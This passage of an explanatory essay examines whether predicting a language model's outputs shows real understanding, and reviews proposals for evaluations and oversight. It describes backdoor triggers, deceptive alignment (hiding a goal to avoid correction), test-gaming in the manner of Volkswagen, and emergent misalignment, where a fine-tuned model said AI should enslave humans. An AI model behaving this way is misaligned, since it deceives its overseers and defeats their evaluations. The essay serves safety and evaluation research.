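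Several commenters on Turner's post pointed out that a dishonest developer could exploit the same weakness by making a model easy to predict under test conditions and leaving it unpredictable elsewhere. One compared this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions during official tests. Turner said the comparison worried him. He was less concerned about a proposal to push the model towards very simple word statistics and then predict those, because he thought doing so would make the model noticeably worse.

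Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained models that gave harmful answers only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Someone who had never seen the trigger could have predicted the answers to ordinary prompts without knowing that the harmful behaviour existed.

### Predicting the effect of internal edits

Turner's most promising reply suggested a different test, in which developers predict what a model will output after someone changes its internal activity. An experimenter might switch off a component, copy in activity recorded while the model processed another prompt, or add a pattern to the existing activity. Web text contains no record of what a model writes with a component switched off, so knowing the text would not be enough to predict the output.

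Such a test could separate two theories. For example, Lindsey and colleagues replaced a model's Texas features with California ones. Someone who thinks the model has simply memorised a link between Dallas and Austin will correctly predict "Austin" before the swap, but will not expect "Sacramento" after it.

Yet a person can predict the effect of some edits while understanding little. Researchers can compare a model's internal activity with and without a trait to find a pattern they can use to strengthen or weaken it. Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind *Emergent Misalignment*, described this pattern in an interview with 80,000 Hours as a knob for increasing or decreasing "evil". His interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, notes that the knob lets researchers influence behaviour but does not explain the model's full conception of evil. Someone who has used it a few times can predict that turning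 it up will produce worse answers, just as Bill could predict that a higher thermostat setting would burn more fuel.

A demanding test would therefore require the developer to predict both the intended effects and the side effects of edits she has not tried. For example, she might have to say whether turning down "evil" would also make the model worse at writing crime fiction. If she has learned only what turning down "evil" usually does, she has little basis for an answer.

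Researchers also check explanations with a method called causal scrubbing, in which they replace the parts of a network's activity that are irrelevant according to an explanation with activity from other inputs. If the explanation is right, the behaviour should stay roughly the same. Hubinger pointed out that an empty explanation can pass this test. If someone claims that every part of the network matters for every behaviour, the experimenter has nothing to replace. According to a commenter on his post, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research was trying to fix this by penalising larger explanations and letting an opponent look for supposedly irrelevant parts that do affect the output.

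Other tools are designed to read a network's activity instead of changing it. An activation oracle, for example, is a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in ordinary words. It could in principle reveal a plan to deceive that the outputs do not show. Qureshi describes the results so far as promising but mixed. A developer would still need interventions to check whether the oracle's description was true.

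Predicting the effects of edits does not solve the problem of untestable situations. A developer who correctly predicts how 500 edits to a network affect its outputs on ordinary prompts has shown that she knows something about the network's internal causes, but she could still be unaware of a component that becomes active only in a situation nobody can create.

### What Turner withdrew

Turner first presented the test as a sufficient condition for deploying a powerful language model. Hubinger replied that nobody should treat a pass as proof of safety without a strong reason to believe that prediction carries over to dangerous cases. Turner agreed, and on 26 June 2023 he edited the post to say that the test was not sufficient, though he still thought it could be one useful test among several. He had been thinking of the models he expected developers to build, whose outputs they would predict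 throughout training, not of the worst possible network.

On 26 March 2024 he added that he no longer endorsed the post because he had realised he did not believe in deceptive alignment, the idea that a model might behave well to avoid correction while pursuing a hidden goal. He was referring to pretrained models, and no longer thought that pretraining a large language model was inherently dangerous. His change of mind was about the danger, so it leaves open how much understanding precise prediction requires.

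### Judging the reasons instead

Hubinger proposed "understanding-based evaluations", in which evaluators would examine why a developer thinks she understands her model. She would have to show that she knows what sort of model her training produced and why. More capable models would require more understanding. She could use any method, including studying the network's internals or reasoning from how she trained it.

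He admitted that it was very unclear how anyone could prove that they understand a model. In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, he named the key assumption behind each type of evaluation, but wrote three question marks for understanding-based ones. He called measuring understanding a critical open problem.

He did suggest some partial tests. A developer might have to explain every past failure of her models, or remove an unwanted behaviour solely by deleting training data. The second test would show that she knew which data had taught the model what, but it would be very expensive because she would have to retrain the model each time.

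Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, make a related proposal for regulation. Developers would have to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, for example that they have considered all the important threats and that the test tasks are good substitutes for real ones. Regulators would halt development if a developer could not justify these assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart think developers cannot currently justify many of them well.

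Judging a developer's reasons would catch one who predicts well because she knows web text. But it has the same faults as explanation tests, since someone has to decide whether her account is true or just persuasive. A sensible evaluator would ask what the account implies about a new case and then check, which is a prediction test on cases chosen to test the account. Hubinger's approach therefore works best as a way to choose which predictions to ask for. If a developer's account mentions a particular component, the evaluator can ask what happens without it, whereas hundreds of random prompts might never test the disputed point.

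### Prediction evaluations

Developers and regulators may also want to know something more modest than whether anyone understands a model, namely how far they can rely on its test results. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes "prediction evaluations" for this purpose. His main example is a regulator that licenses high-risk models:

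1. A developer submits a model and the results of her own evaluations.
2. The regulator builds a second set of evaluations, with the same category of task but more varied inputs.
3. The developer reads a detailed description of the new set, in a controlled setting where she cannot run the model on it.
4. She predicts for each task whether the model will succeed.
5. The regulator runs the evaluations and compares the results with her predictions.

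The regulator can make the test harder by describing the new tasks only in general terms or by limiting the predictor's time and computing power. If she predicts badly, the regulator has reason to doubt her claims about how the model will behave in use. It could then ask for more evaluations, require closer monitoring or block the release.

Chan gives accuracy near 50% on yes/no questions as an example of poor performance, but this baseline suits only a model that succeeds about half the time. If a model succeeds at 80% of tasks, a developer who says "yes" every time gets 80% right. Chan's other suggestion avoids this problem by comparing the developer with people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and how much computing power was used to train it.

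A developer can score well without understanding the mechanism. She may have used scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the performance of earlier models, to predict the performance of the new one. A good score may still be enough for a regulator deciding how much to trust test results, just as a weather service with a good record is useful even if its forecasters cannot explain every storm. But extending a curve fitted to earlier models will not predict a change that none of them went through.

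Chan is unsure whether testing developers' predictions is worth the effort. A developer could spend the same effort on running more evaluations without predicting anything. Developers may also all predict about equally badly, which would leave little point in testing each one. And if the regulator penalises developers more heavily for underestimating dangerous capabilities, they will learn to overestimate them. One of his remedies is to grade the reasoning as well as the prediction, so that a vague argument scores lower than a good one for the same answer. This brings his proposal close to Hubinger's.

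### How well researchers have forecast models

Emergent misalignment shows how badly expectations can fail. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering requests for code with insecure code and not mentioning the flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, 20% of the trained model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model. In some answers, it said that AI should enslave humans. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code that users had requested for a computer security class, at least in the main tests.

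The researchers asked people to predict this result before revealing it. Evans told 80,000 Hours that those people did not expect it, and that he knew of no theory that had predicted it. The survey was small and informal, so it is weak evidence about researchers in general, but it is better than asking people after they know the result. One reader wrote that the result had surprised him but seemed obvious with hindsight. Another had suspected that malicious behaviour might spread, but not that a model trained on bad code would express Nazi sympathies.

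Turner's test would probably have exposed this gap. He claimed it would stop developers from approving a slightly retrained model without checking that they could still predict it. A developer who assumed that training on 6,000 coding examples would leave the model's other answers unchanged would have made large errors on prompts where those answers had changed, if the regulator had included any.

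Explanations came later. Evans suggests that it may be easier for a model to change the whole character of the assistant it plays than to learn an odd character who is malicious only about code. He also thinks weaker models showed less of the effect because they were less able to recognise why the hidden flaws were harmful. He says neither is a full explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises follow-up studies for mostly reporting coincidental discoveries instead of exploring the effect systematically from unified principles. It investigates whether similarities in a model's internal representations can explain the spread.

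Researchers also forecast what AI systems can do. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), twelve of the coauthors estimated in advance the chance that an AI agent would write a paper good enough for the researchers who had originally studied the question. Seven put it at 30% or less, four at 40% to 60%, and one at 95%. The original researchers rejected both of the agents' results. If the two attempts were independent, two failures would have a 1 in 400 chance under the 95% estimate. The chance would be 64% under an estimate of 20% and 36% under an estimate of 40%, so the study can hardly rank the other forecasters. Seven of the twelve also expected any failure to come from a lack of creativity and judgement, and that prediction tests their view of the agents more directly than the probability estimate does.

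A much larger test used AI forecasters instead of people. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a given bad behaviour, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The questions covered 17 models and 32 datasets, and the team tested forecasters on stronger models and new datasets.

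They scored the forecasts partly by ranking. Take one case in which the bad behaviour increased and one in which it did not. The score is the share of such pairs in which the forecaster gave the first case the higher probability, so guessing earns 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when the researchers simply asked them. Models asked about their own future behaviour scored 0.448. A simple statistical forecaster scored 0.801, using

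log-odds of an increase = w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b

Here α is how often that behaviour had increased in earlier training runs, γ is how coherently the dataset pushes towards it, B is how strongly the dataset pushes towards bad behaviour of any kind, and b is how often the model already behaved that way. γ and B are based on scores from an AI auditor that read the dataset, and the weights w came from earlier cases. The forecaster's predictions depended far more on B than on γ.

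The formula does not describe how training changes a network. The forecaster relies on the fact that data which push strongly towards one kind of bad behaviour tend to produce other kinds too, and it would work equally well whatever the explanation for this. This counts against the claim that forecasting a model's behaviour always requires a mechanistic model. It does not refute Turner, because a yes/no forecast about a whole training run is far less detailed than a prediction of the exact probabilities of the next token.

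The forecaster was right only 69.7% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of increases and non-increases. The researchers measured bad behaviour with multiple-choice questions and used datasets of only 1,000 examples, so the forecaster's accuracy may not carry over to open conversation or to other kinds of training.

Chen, Lee and colleagues then tried something close to Hubinger's test of deleting data. They used the forecasts to find and remove harmful examples from UltraChat, a collection of conversations for training chatbots. Of the four ways of editing the data that they compared, forecast-guided deletion led to the smallest increase in bad behaviour on the multiple-choice questions, or tied for it. The results were mixed when compared with random deletion of the same number of examples. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, bad behaviour rose by 0.09 after forecast-guided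 deletion and by 0.13 with no deletion, a difference that could be due to chance.
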